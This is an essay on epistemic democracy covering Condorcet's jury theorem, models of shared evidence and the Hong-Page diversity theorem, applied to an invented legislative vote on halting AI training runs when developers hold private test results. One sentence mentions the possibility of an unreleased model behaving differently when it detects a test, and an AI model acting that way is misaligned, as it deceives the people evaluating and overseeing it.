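# Epistemic democracy and the evidence needed for good collective decisions about technology

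## What it means for a democracy to decide well

Epistemic democracy is the view in political philosophy that democracy is justified at least partly because it tends to reach correct decisions. "Epistemic" means "having to do with knowledge", and epistemic democrats hold that large groups of political equals are good at finding things out. They use this claim to supplement, or sometimes replace, the more familiar defence that democracy treats people fairly. Most of the literature is about general questions of law and justice. Decisions about technology are a harder test for the view, because often only a few people have the facts that would settle them. In artificial intelligence, for example, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers) also run many of the tests that indicate how dangerous those models are.

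### Fair procedures and correct decisions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy broadly as any method of making binding group decisions in which the members are in some sense equals at an essential stage. Referendums and parliaments elected by citizens both fit this definition. One can defend such a method intrinsically, by values in the method itself, or instrumentally, by comparing its results with those of other methods.

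A purely procedural defence of democracy values it intrinsically. Majority rule gives every citizen an equal say, including those who lose, and on this view a fair vote is enough to justify a decision. Other defences appeal to results, but only some of these are epistemic. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He explained this by incentives, since politicians who face elections have reason to respond to the hungry. Epistemic democrats argue instead that, under the right conditions, democratic procedures identify the correct decision more reliably than the alternatives do.

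Calling a decision "correct" here requires an *independent standard*, a measure of correctness that does not depend on how the decision was made. In a criminal trial, for example, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever the jury concludes, so one can ask how often juries get it right. In politics, epistemic democrats usually take justice or the common good as the standard. The philosopher David Estlund explains in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997) that the standard must be logically independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision, but may still refer to an imaginary one. A real parliament's decisions can therefore be judged against what free and equal citizens would agree on in ideal discussion, and may fall short of it.

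Estlund's best-known argument is that fairness alone cannot explain why anyone should prefer voting to a random choice. When people disagree over two options, a coin toss is as fair as any method. Yet hardly anyone would accept a coin toss as a way to set tax policy, so people must want more than fairness from a vote. Estlund argues that appealing to discussion does not save a purely procedural view, because a community could deliberate and then draw at random from all the options that still have at least one supporter, which would also be fair to everyone. If a vote would be better than that draw, the likely reason is that the better arguments will have won more support, and calling some arguments better presupposes a standard independent of the procedure.

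Proceduralists can answer Estlund's comparison with a coin flip. Melissa Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, rejects the comparison because political decisions should be sensitive to reasons and a coin is not. In the view she calls judgment democracy, which draws on Robert Dahl, Thomas Christiano and Jeremy Waldron, a fair procedure lets citizens refine their judgments in public debate and then counts those judgments equally. The procedure has authority because it respects citizens in this way, whether or not the vote discovers any truth. Fabienne Peter, in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, also does without an independent standard of correctness, and requires the process to be both politically and epistemically fair. The coin comparison does not obviously defeat either position.

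Both sides of this dispute can object when a firm withholds a fact that bears on a vote, so the dispute matters less here than one might expect. An epistemic democrat objects that the vote is less likely to be correct. A judgment democrat cannot object on that ground, but she also wants institutions to inform citizens' judgments, and in this case they have failed to do so.

Estlund's epistemic proceduralism bases a decision's legitimacy on the procedure that produced it rather than on whether the decision is correct. The procedure must be fair, and there must be a case, acceptable to all reasonable citizens, that it does better than chance and is more accurate than the alternatives. He contrasts this with what he calls a correctness theory, which he attributes to Rousseau. Under that theory only correct decisions bind, so an outvoted citizen who thinks the majority mistaken will also think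 herself free to disobey. Under epistemic proceduralism, a law can be binding even if the legislature voted wrongly because it lacked some fact. But if legislatures regularly lack such facts, the case for the procedure's accuracy weakens, and so does its legitimacy.

Estlund rejects epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, which an independent standard for good decisions may seem to support. He argues that reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgment to anyone, however wise. On this argument, a technology's developer has no right to decide whether the public should run a risk. But because the argument concerns only moral judgment, it leaves open how far citizens must rely on the developer to learn how large the risk is.

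Philosophers have three main explanations of why democracies might decide well. The first is majority voting. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is right slightly more often than wrong, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. The second is diversity, because people who approach a problem in different ways can find solutions that a group of the ablest individuals, thinking alike, would miss. The third is deliberation, because discussion before a vote brings out information and objections that different citizens hold. All three explanations assume that the participants already have evidence or can get it.

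### From Condorcet to the present

Epistemic democrats like to cite Aristotle, who compared the judgment of the many to a feast that many people supply, and Rousseau, who held that citizens vote to give their opinion about the general will. Schwartzberg warns that almost none of the older texts defends democracy on epistemic grounds without qualification. The mathematical work began with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 essay on majority decisions, which democratic theorists used little until the 1980s.

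The modern epistemic view of democracy grew out of a dispute over whether election results express a popular will. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker drew on social choice theory, the formal study of how individual preferences combine into collective ones, to argue that voting outcomes are too unstable and ambiguous to do so. He argued that the purpose of elections is to let voters remove officials. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied that a vote might be evidence of the popular will without constituting it. Joshua Cohen developed a similar idea in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986).

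Cohen's account, as Schwartzberg describes it, has three parts. First, there is a standard of correct decisions that is independent of current consensus and vote outcomes. Second, a vote expresses a belief about what that standard requires, whereas Riker had taken it to express a preference. Third, people adjust their beliefs partly in response to what others believe, because those beliefs are also evidence. Cohen based the standard on John Rawls's principles of justice, which include equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

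By then Cohen was already turning towards deliberative democracy, which bases legitimacy on public discussion. It dominated democratic theory for at least two decades, but its early advocates mostly left truth aside. Estlund and Landemore (2018), in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*, think this was probably due to the influence of Rawls, who had declined to base political principles on claims to truth. The early advocates instead valued discussion for the respect and equality it expressed.

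Estlund's work from the 1990s onward brought correctness back into the field. Elizabeth Anderson, in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), compared three models and preferred John Dewey's, in which citizens learn by experiment and use elections and protests to correct failed policies. Her case study was of community forestry groups in South Asia that had damaged their ability to learn by excluding women. Hélène Landemore, in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012), argued that a group's cognitive diversity contributes more to its intelligence than its members' individual ability does. She offered this as a supplement to arguments from fairness. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), reinterpreted Condorcet's assumptions about voters so that jury theorems might apply to real electorates.

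It is hard to check whether a democracy decides well. Richard Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, compares the epistemic democrat with a chemist who needs a thermometer to learn the water's temperature but must already know the temperature to test the thermometer. One can't know that a decision was just without knowing that the procedure is reliable, which in turn requires knowing which of its decisions were just. It is easier to check whether somebody holds evidence that the voters lack and that would change what they ought to decide, because this doesn't require knowing which decision is right.

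### A vote on training runs

Suppose that a legislature answerable to voters must either permit or halt a class of AI training runs, the long computations that produce new models. The danger is real if the runs would cause a disaster. The public would want a halt if the probability of disaster exceeded 5%, and would otherwise let the runs go ahead. On all the public evidence the probability is 2%, so the legislature is set to permit them. One developer, however, has an internal test result that nobody outside the company has seen. (The numbers are invented.)

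That result is *private evidence*: the firm holds it and the people making the collective decision do not. How far it should move them depends on how much likelier the result is if the danger is real than if it is not, a quantity called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

odds of danger after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98. If the result is five times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 10 to 98, which is a probability of 10/108, or about 9%. Because that is above 5%, the best-supported decision changes from permitting to halting. If the result is only twice as likely when the danger is real, the odds become 4 to 98, a probability of about 4%, and permitting remains the best-supported decision. The decision changes at a likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

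Evidence is *decisive* if adding it to what is already public would change which option is best supported. The five-to-one result is decisive, unlike the two-to-one result.

Evidence can justify a decision without being conclusive. At 9% the runs are still probably harmless, and most halts on such evidence would prove needless, but halting is the better policy given what the public wants. If 20 of 1,000 situations like this one were dangerous, a test that gives an alarming result in half of the dangerous situations and a tenth of the safe ones would raise 10 true alarms and 98 false ones. A threshold of 5% suits people who think a disaster is 19 times as bad as a needless halt, because at that probability the expected losses from halting and continuing are equal. For them, halting at every alarm would prevent harm equal to 190 needless halts while causing 98. If the test caught only a fifth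 of the dangerous situations and raised as many false alarms, it would prevent harm equal to only 76 needless halts, and the public would do better to ignore it.

Whether a result is decisive also depends on what else people know. If the public evidence had pointed to 1%, the five-to-one result would have raised the probability to just under 5% and would not have changed the decision. Weak results can also be decisive when combined. If two developers each hold a two-to-one result from unrelated tests, together the results raise the probability from 2% to about 7.5%, although neither firm has a decisive result to report. Decisive evidence can also be reassuring. With a public estimate of 8%, a result twice as likely if the runs are safe as if they are dangerous would lower the probability to about 4% and change the decision from halting the runs to permitting them.

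### What the example simplifies

A real legislature has more than two options. It could cap the size of the runs, or allow them only after outside testing. Condorcet's theorem partly survives this complication. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, describes an extension by Christian List and Goodin to any number of options. But adding options changes which evidence is decisive. If the public would want outside testing at any probability above 3%, the two-to-one result becomes decisive, even though it made no difference to the choice between permitting and halting.

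The example also bases the independent standard on facts, where it is least controversial. Some critics of epistemic democracy object that political choices are about values, so voters have no truth to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this depends largely on the question. British voters asked whether they prefer to remain in the European Union would state a preference, while voters asked whether membership is better for the country would make a judgment that could be true or false. The 2016 referendum asked whether the country "should" remain, and they say that whether this has a correct answer depends on how one reads the word and on one's view of ethics. The vote on training runs also involves both facts and values. Whether the runs would cause a disaster is a factual question, but citizens who agree that the probability is 9% can still disagree about whether to halt them, because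 they value the benefits differently or object to who would bear the risk.

A single public threshold hides that disagreement. The five-to-one result would not be decisive at a threshold of 10%, but even the two-to-one result would be at 3%. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 3% means treating a disaster as about 32 times as bad as a needless halt, rather than 9 times as bad, and no laboratory result can settle which is right. A developer's staff therefore cannot tell from a test alone whether its result is decisive. They would also have to make assumptions about how much risk the public will accept and what other firms have found.

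## The case from majority voting and Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem is the first and simplest of a family of results about how a group's size affects its chance of deciding correctly. It applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct by a standard independent of the vote. The competence premise is that every voter has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, and that p exceeds one half whichever option is correct. The independence premise is that, given which option is correct, how the others voted provides no further information about any one person's vote. If both premises hold, increasing the number of voters (keeping it odd to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be correct, and the probability that it is correct approaches 1 as the group grows.

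### Why large majorities are reliable

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, compare such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If the coin lands on the correct side 55% of the time, three tosses can easily give a wrong majority. Over thousands of tosses, the share of correct results settles close to 55% by the law of large numbers, which is a majority. The same reasoning works for any p above one half.

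Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, give the exact probability that a majority of n voters is correct:

P(n, p) = sum of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. With p at 55%, a majority of three is right about 57% of the time, a majority of 11 about 63%, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 over 99.9%. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would reach a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. The arithmetic is just as powerful in the other direction. If each voter is right 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost never.

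Arrhenius and Markström explain that a very large group is reliable even if its voters are not equally competent, as long as their average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin. But when competence varies, adding voters can make a small group less reliable. If two people who are right 55% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority of the three is right only about 75% of the time.

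### Goodin and Spiekermann's case for the many

Goodin and Spiekermann base their defence of democracy on this theorem, which they say most people have dismissed as a mathematical curiosity. They argue that majorities tend to find the truth under conditions that real electorates can meet, which Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2020) lists as competence, independence and sincerity. In their account, individual citizens need only be slightly more likely to be right than a coin toss, because the majority becomes more likely to be right as the electorate grows.

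This gives epistemic democrats an answer to people who would leave hard decisions to a well-informed few. In *The Federalist*, American constitution-makers defended the Electoral College by arguing that a small, informed group would choose a president better than the public could. Goodin and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic aspects of representative government*, ask how much better the members of such a group would have to be to make up for the loss of so many votes. By the formula above, to match 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, each member of a committee of nine would have to be right slightly more than 90% of the time, and a single expert more than 99.9% of the time.

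The comparison leaves out the time that people need to become competent. Arrhenius and Markström model a fixed amount of working time that either one person uses or three people split, and assume that competence rises steadily from one half as a person studies the question. If everyone learns at the same speed, the single person does at least as well as the three. The three do better for every amount of time only if each of them learns more than three times as fast as the single person, for example because they teach one another. A citizen who spends ten minutes on a technical question may have a competence not much above one half.

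Goodin and Spiekermann's third condition, sincerity, is easier to defend. A juror who thinks the defendant guilty might reason that her vote matters only if the other jurors are evenly split, and that that many votes to acquit would be evidence of innocence. She would then vote to acquit against her own judgment, and if every juror did the same, they would acquit someone they all believed guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that an even split is so unlikely in a large electorate that a slight wish to vote honestly will outweigh this reasoning.

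They also offer a general argument that voters are competent. Someone whose judgments were systematically worse than chance could become competent by reversing them, so systematic incompetence should not last once people notice it. This seems right for judgments people make often and can check afterwards, like weather forecasts. It gives little reason to think voters are competent to decide whether to permit a new kind of AI training run, because they rarely face that question and may never find out whether they answered it correctly.

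### Why votes are correlated

Most of the trouble with the theorem comes from its assumption that votes are independent. A secret ballot prevents one person's vote from influencing another's, but the votes can still be correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming. The economists cannot communicate with one another, but if they all rely on the same published figures, and those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of them will be wrong. The same will happen if they share a mistaken theory about how certain financial assets behave, or even if bad weather gives them all a headache. One economist's wrong answer is therefore evidence that a common cause is at work, which makes it more likely that the next economist is wrong too, and the classical independence assumption rules this out.

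When voters' competence is close to one half, even a small correlation between their votes can make a large group much less accurate. In one model, each voter other than an opinion leader copies that leader with a fixed probability. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that large groups still become infallible if, and only if, this probability is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that a voter judges correctly by herself. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she does not copy the leader and also judges correctly by herself, and the probability of both must exceed one half for the majority in a large group to be reliably right. For voters who are right 55% of the time, the limit is about 9%. If each voter has a 10% chance of copying a leader who is also right 55% of the time, the majority in a huge electorate follows the leader and is right 55% of the time.

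Krishna Ladha's work on correlated votes, which Arrhenius and Markström summarise, leads to a similar conclusion. Ladha proved that a majority's reliability is at least

d² / (σ² + d²),

where d is the number of correct votes expected beyond half the total, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. Correlation between votes increases σ². In a very large electorate of voters who are right 55% of the time, the guaranteed reliability is close to certainty if the votes are uncorrelated and only about 50% if the average correlation between two votes is 0.01. This is a minimum, and the true reliability may be much higher, because the formula takes account only of correlations between pairs of voters. Still, a defender of majority rule who relies on the theorem's guarantee has to show that votes are very nearly uncorrelated, and voters who read the same news are unlikely to meet that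 standard.

### Large groups are fallible but better than small ones

Dietrich and Spiekermann use a narrower form of independence, in which votes are independent given the decision problem. They define the problem as the correct answer together with everything that influences more than one voter, including shared evidence, theories and surroundings. Once the problem is fixed, only private influences still vary between voters, such as how tired or attentive each one is, so it is plausible that their votes are independent.

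The competence premise also needs to change, because good average competence is not enough to make larger groups better. Suppose that half of all problems are easy, so that each voter is right 99% of the time, and half are difficult, so that each is right 49% of the time. A single voter is then right 74% of the time on average. A huge electorate is right only half the time, because it is almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the difficult ones. The decline is slow because 49% is so close to one half. A majority vote among 101 people is still right about 71% of the time, and one among 10,001 people about 51%.

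Dietrich and Spiekermann assume instead that voters' competence varies from problem to problem and is more often high than low. Voters must be at least as likely to face a problem on which their competence is 60% as one on which it is 40%, at least as likely to face one at 70% as one at 30%, and so on. They prove a new theorem from this assumption. As the group grows, its majority becomes more reliable on average across problems, but its reliability approaches the share of problems that are easy plus half the share on which competence is exactly 50%. If 80% of problems are easy and 20% difficult, the limit is 80%.

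This is a more believable defence of majority rule than Condorcet's. It also gives a reason to value education and discussion, since anything that turns difficult problems into easy ones raises the limit. Neither seems to matter in the classical model, because large electorates are already infallible.

But the theorem is about an average over many problems, so whether it applies depends on which problems are included. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, people may be competent at judging guilt or innocence in general but incompetent when a seemingly honest witness is lying. Voters may likewise be right about most matters of public policy but wrong about most technology decisions in which a few firms hold the decisive evidence. If so, the premise that voters are competent fails for those decisions, and a larger electorate may do worse on them than a smaller one.

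### From the world to the evidence to the votes

An earlier model, from Dietrich and List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2002), isolates the role of evidence. In Condorcet's setting, each voter receives a separate signal from the world. In Dietrich and List's model, the world produces a body of evidence, and all the voters base their votes on it. In a trial, for example, the defendant's guilt or innocence affects what witnesses say and what the police find at the scene, and the jurors have only this evidence to judge by.

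The body of evidence, E, is the source of all the voters' information, though no voter needs to have seen all of it. One juror may miss a witness's hesitation that another notices, and two jurors may interpret the same smile differently.

For each possible body of evidence E, the ideal reading f(E) is the vote of an imaginary observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but does not know the truth. Dietrich and List suggest that this observer starts with a prior probability of guilt, revises it by Bayes' rule, and votes to convict if the result exceeds a threshold, which is a normative choice. In the vote on training runs, the public wants a halt if the probability of disaster exceeds 5%, so f(E) is "halt" whenever the public evidence puts the probability above 5%.

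Even the ideal reading of the evidence can be wrong. In Dietrich and List's example, wind carries an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If that person has no alibi, the ideal reading is that they are guilty.

The model has three premises:

- The true state of the world affects the votes only through the evidence.
- Given the evidence, each voter has a probability greater than one half of voting as the ideal observer would. Competence here means skill at reading evidence, and it may be 95% when the evidence is overwhelming and 55% when it is thin or ambiguous.
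- Given the evidence, the votes are independent of one another.

Now suppose that the training runs really are dangerous, so that halting is correct. Let q be the probability that the evidence is not misleading in this state, which means that its ideal reading is to halt. Let M be the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading, whatever that reading is. The majority can reach the correct decision in two ways. The evidence may support a halt and the majority may read it correctly, with probability q × M. Or the evidence may support permitting the runs and the majority may misread it, with probability (1 − q) × (1 − M). The probability of a correct majority is therefore

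P = qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

Once the evidence is fixed, Condorcet's theorem applies to M. The votes are independent and each is more likely than not to match the ideal reading, so M tends to 1 as the electorate grows. The second term then tends to 0, and P tends to q. The formula assumes that voters read all bodies of evidence equally well. Dietrich and List prove the same limit without this assumption by averaging over all the bodies of evidence that the state might produce.

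Adding voters brings a majority closer to the best reading of the evidence, but it doesn't correct for missing or misleading evidence. The size of a majority also doesn't show that it is right. In a large electorate, the winning side's share of the vote approaches the probability that a voter reads that particular evidence correctly. A 95% majority means that the evidence was easy to read, and misleading evidence that was equally easy to read would produce just as large a majority.

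The limit also affects how much an outsider can learn from the result. In the article's published version, Dietrich and List (2004) show that if the standard of reasonable doubt is strict enough, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt. The vote on training runs has a similar limit. Suppose that the public evidence supports a halt in 60% of dangerous situations and 10% of safe ones. A vote to halt by a huge electorate is then six times as likely if the danger is real, so it would raise a 2% probability of disaster to about 11%. That is enough to justify a halt, but a hundred million more votes would not raise the probability further.

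### More voters or more evidence

The table applies the formula to an electorate when the true state is the dangerous one. Each voter has a 55% chance of matching the ideal reading of the evidence, and all the numbers are invented.

| Voters | M | P if q = 0.4 | P if q = 0.6 | P if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| 101 | 84.4% | 43.1% | 56.9% | 77.5% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 89.9% |
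| No limit | 100% | 40% | 60% | 90% |

If q is 0.6, adding voters can raise the majority's reliability to 60% at most. If q is 0.4, adding voters makes the majority less likely to halt the dangerous runs, because the evidence is usually misleading and a larger group is less likely to reach the right answer by misreading it.

Because danger is rare, even an ideal reading of the evidence can be wrong more often than right in the dangerous state, which is the only state q describes. If the starting probability of danger is 2%, an ideal observer would favour a halt only if the public evidence were about 2.6 times as likely under danger as under safety. If only four in ten dangerous situations produce public evidence that strong, q is 0.4 although the observer has made no mistake. It will be lower still if firms withhold their most alarming results. Dietrich and Spiekermann make a related point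 in reply to Estlund, who doubts that voters are competent in Condorcet's sense. They argue that when one option is correct only in very specific circumstances, people easily fail to recognise those circumstances, and may be right less than half the time when they occur and nearly always right when they do not.

This is not an argument for a smaller electorate. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 situations are dangerous, and that the public evidence is misleading in 60% of the dangerous situations but only 5% of the safe ones. A huge electorate would miss 12 of the 20 dangers and order 49 needless halts. A single voter with 55% competence would miss about 10 dangers and order about 446 needless halts. The electorate does worse in the rare dangerous situations, where most is at stake, but it does far less harm overall. Even if a disaster is 19 times as bad as a needless halt, the electorate's errors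 are equivalent to 277 needless halts, against about 640 for the single voter.

Evidence can correct that weakness. In the case where q is 0.6, suppose one developer has an internal test that gives a decisive warning in three quarters of the dangerous situations where the public evidence misleads. If the developer always publishes the result, and the result never makes a correct reading wrong, q rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. Eleven voters with the result would then be right almost 61% of the time, more than any number of voters could achieve without it.

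Publishing the result would achieve little if few people voted. A single voter who has the result is right 54% of the time, less often than a majority of 1,001 voters who lack it. The evidence limits how reliable the group can become, and the number of voters determines how close it gets to that limit. So the model supports a large part of Goodin and Spiekermann's case, if the voters' evidence is good.

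Better education can't replace the missing result. It would help voters interpret the available evidence, but a large electorate already does that almost perfectly. If the public evidence is misleading, voters who interpret it better will more reliably reach the wrong answer.

### When voters have evidence of their own

A defender of majority rule can reply that citizens don't depend on one common pool of evidence. They use AI systems at work, see what happens to their colleagues, and form their own impressions. Dietrich and List accept that Condorcet's original theorem would apply if each juror saw the scene of the crime from a different angle and these views were independent given the truth. Each extra juror would then add new evidence as well as another person to interpret it. Even weak evidence would then be enough. If each voter's own experience led to the right answer 51% of the time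 in the dangerous state, an electorate of millions would almost certainly vote to halt the runs.

But separate observations are not always independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe doctors who each test the same patient for a virus, using the same kind of test. If something about the patient's body interferes with the test, all the results will be wrong, and adding doctors will not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it is roughly realistic to assume that independent evidence grows with the group when people can produce new information, as in laboratory experiments, but that political decisions usually have to rely on a limited body of facts.

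A mixed electorate is more realistic than either extreme. Suppose that the public evidence is misleading and that most people read it as the ideal observer would 55% of the time, so that 45% of them vote to halt by mistake. The rest ignore it and vote on independent evidence of their own, which is right 70% of the time. A large electorate will halt the runs if this second group is more than a fifth of all voters. If the public evidence is easier to read, so that 80% of people follow it to the wrong answer, the second group has to be more than three fifths. (These numbers are invented too.)

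The same calculation answers the objection that a developer's staff are citizens and can vote. If everyone else has 55% competence, staff who all know about the danger and vote to halt can change the outcome only if they make up more than about 9% of voters, or nine million people in an electorate of 100 million. A few thousand informed employees will almost never decide the vote, though one of them could change it by publishing what they know.

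The reply is fairly plausible for questions about effects that many people experience separately, such as whether AI tools make serious mistakes in ordinary work, whether employers are using them to replace staff, or whether fraud with imitated voices is becoming common. A nurse and an accountant will have seen different things, and neither needs a developer's test results to report them. People's experiences are still partly correlated, because many people use the same few systems and read the same stories about them, but an electorate could know more about these questions than any company does.

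It is much less plausible for questions about what an unreleased model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. Ordinary users have used only earlier models, with the developer's safeguards in place, and would probably have had the same harmless experience whether or not the new model was dangerous. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind, even when it is pooled from a hundred million people.

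Outside researchers are in a better position, since they can run their own experiments on any model they can access. But they are too few to decide a vote. They affect it mainly by publishing, which adds to the common body of evidence and can raise q.

Once a model is in wide use, hospitals, companies and individuals separately notice its effects, and the electorate gradually acquires the independent evidence that Condorcet's theorem requires. But a vote on whether to permit the training run takes place before any of them has observed those effects.

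## The case from diverse problem solvers

The argument from diversity concerns how a group finds good options before a majority vote chooses among them. It comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), in which the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page use a mathematical model to argue that a random group of capable people can solve a hard problem better than a group of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to think alike. Landemore uses this result to defend the rule of the many.

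### How the model works

The model consists of a set of possible solutions and a value function, V, that gives each solution a score. If the solutions are engine designs, V could be their efficiency. Each problem solver, or agent, has a *heuristic*, a rule for which solutions to try next. She moves to a new solution whenever she finds one with a higher score, and stops when her rule leads to nothing better. The solution where she stops is a local optimum for her, though a better one may exist.

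When one agent gets stuck, another takes over from the same point, so the group stops only at a solution that no member can improve. For example, an engineer who adjusts only the fuel mixture will eventually run out of improvements. A second engineer who does the same would find no more, but a colleague who alters the shape of the cylinders may find some.

Hong and Page tested this in a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 solutions on a circle and gave each a random score between 0 and 100. Each agent searched the circle with a heuristic, which was a list of three different distances with a maximum of 12 or 20 places. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) checks one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever the score is higher, and stops when none of the three distances leads to a higher score. An agent's ability is the average score it reaches from all the starting points. Hong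 and Page ranked every possible agent and compared a group of the best with a random group from the same pool. The table gives the groups' average scores over 50 trials.

| Group size | Longest distance | Best agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random group beat the group of top agents each time, but by less when the groups were larger, because twenty top agents are more varied than ten. However, the agents hardly differed in ability. In one run with a maximum distance of 12, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing agents at random lowered their average ability very little. The simulation doesn't show whether a varied group of much weaker problem solvers would also win.

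### The theorem and its proof

Hong and Page then proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that all agents use the same value function, that one solution has the highest score, and that a group gets stuck only where all its members are stuck. It also makes these assumptions about the agents:

- **Ability.** No agent ever moves to a worse solution, and an agent who has stopped gains nothing by searching again.
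- **Difficulty.** Every agent misses the best solution from at least one starting point.
- **Diversity.** At every solution except the best one, at least one agent in the population would move.
- **Uniqueness.** A single agent has the highest average score.

Agents are drawn at random from the population, and the same agent can be drawn many times. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N > N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn agents outperforms a group made up of the N₁ best agents from N random draws.

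The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six agents. A random group of fifty is like fifty throws, which will almost certainly include all six agents, and together the six can always reach the best solution. The "best fifty" are chosen from 10,000 throws, in which the best agent will come up far more than fifty times, so all fifty are copies of that agent. Each copy gets stuck where the others do, so the fifty perform no better than one agent, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group does better because it includes all six agents, including the best one.

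### Landemore's argument for including everyone

Hong and Page wrote about hiring. Landemore applies their work to politics and adds a premise about uncertainty, and the strongest form of her argument does not require ordinary citizens to be especially competent. A company that knows what problem it has to solve can look for people who are good at that kind of problem. The designers of a political system can't, because nobody can predict which problems a country will face over the coming decades. Any test of political competence will favour people who are good at the problems its writers had in mind, and those people may all get stuck at the same point when a new problem arises.

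Landemore argues that, since nobody knows in advance which ways of thinking a country will need, the most efficient way to have them available is to include everyone in the discussion, or a random sample of citizens where that is impractical. She calls this "numbers trump ability". She accepts that the discussion will rarely end in agreement, so a majority vote follows it. The philosopher Jason Brennan favours giving more power to the knowledgeable, but Landemore argues that leaving people out risks losing an important idea. She thinks an extra uninformed participant would at worst delay the discussion, because the others would filter out bad contributions.

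This is a better argument than the slogan "diversity trumps ability" suggests. It would still have some force if experts usually outperformed citizens, provided that the experts' failures were serious and hard to foresee. But it works only if the model's result holds for real groups and adding a participant does no harm.

### The dispute over the mathematics

Thompson showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. In her counterexample, two solutions tie for second place. One agent would move from one to the other, and another agent would move back, so the diversity assumption holds at both. Neither move is an improvement, and no agent reaches the best solution from either one.

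Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule would solve the problem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, answers that such a rule would only choose between the two tied solutions, whereas the difficulty is that nobody can find the better third one. Page had replied in a 2015 letter that his theorem requires somebody to be able to find a solution of higher value. Hong and Page's informal definition of a local optimum supports that reading, but their formal assumption requires only that somebody would move to a different solution. The error is real but easy to repair, either by ruling out ties or by adopting the condition in Page's letter.

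Thompson's charge of triviality is more serious. If the whole population can always find the best solution and one agent cannot, it is no surprise that the population does better than copies of that agent. The copies also do not behave like people. Thompson writes that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, while ten human painters would divide up the house.

This leaves a gap between the theorem and the advice Page draws from it. Hong and Page ask whether an organisation with 1,000 applicants should hire the twenty best scorers or twenty at random. As Romaniega points out, the theorem does not answer this question or any like it, because the twenty best applicants are different people who may have different ideas. The four conditions Page lists for the result in *Making the Difference* (2007) leave out the copies and the unique best agent. In lecture slides, Page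 (2021) still presented the result as a contest between the best twenty and a random twenty.

The theorem doesn't explain the simulation either. Thompson notes that all the agents get stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest lies within the next 20 places. On a circle of 2,000 points, the chance that it does is about 1%, so the theorem's diversity assumption almost always fails in the simulation.

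Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, since random procedures often perform well in computing. Hong and Page had measured the diversity of two agents by how many positions in their lists differed. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by this measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She argued that they should have done better if diversity were the cause.

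Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019, arguing that it depends on how one measures diversity. The lists Thompson printed from her own run support his argument. Her ten best agents include (10, 6, 17) and (17, 10, 6), which count as completely different on Hong and Page's measure. But both agents check the same three distances ahead, so wherever one gets stuck, the other does too. Her ten best agents cover only 10 of the 20 possible distances between them, while her sample of ten random agents covers 19. A group can also get the highest diversity rating on Hong and Page's measure while covering only ten distances. The random agents probably did better because they could look in more places, a kind of diversity that Hong and Page did not measure.

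### When ability matters more

A different problem is that the simulation assigns scores at random, so a solution's score is unrelated to the scores of its neighbours. An agent who does well on one circle therefore has no particular advantage on another. Berger, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversität und Demokratie*, argue against interpreting such agents as experts. People normally expect an expert's skill to carry over from one problem to the next.

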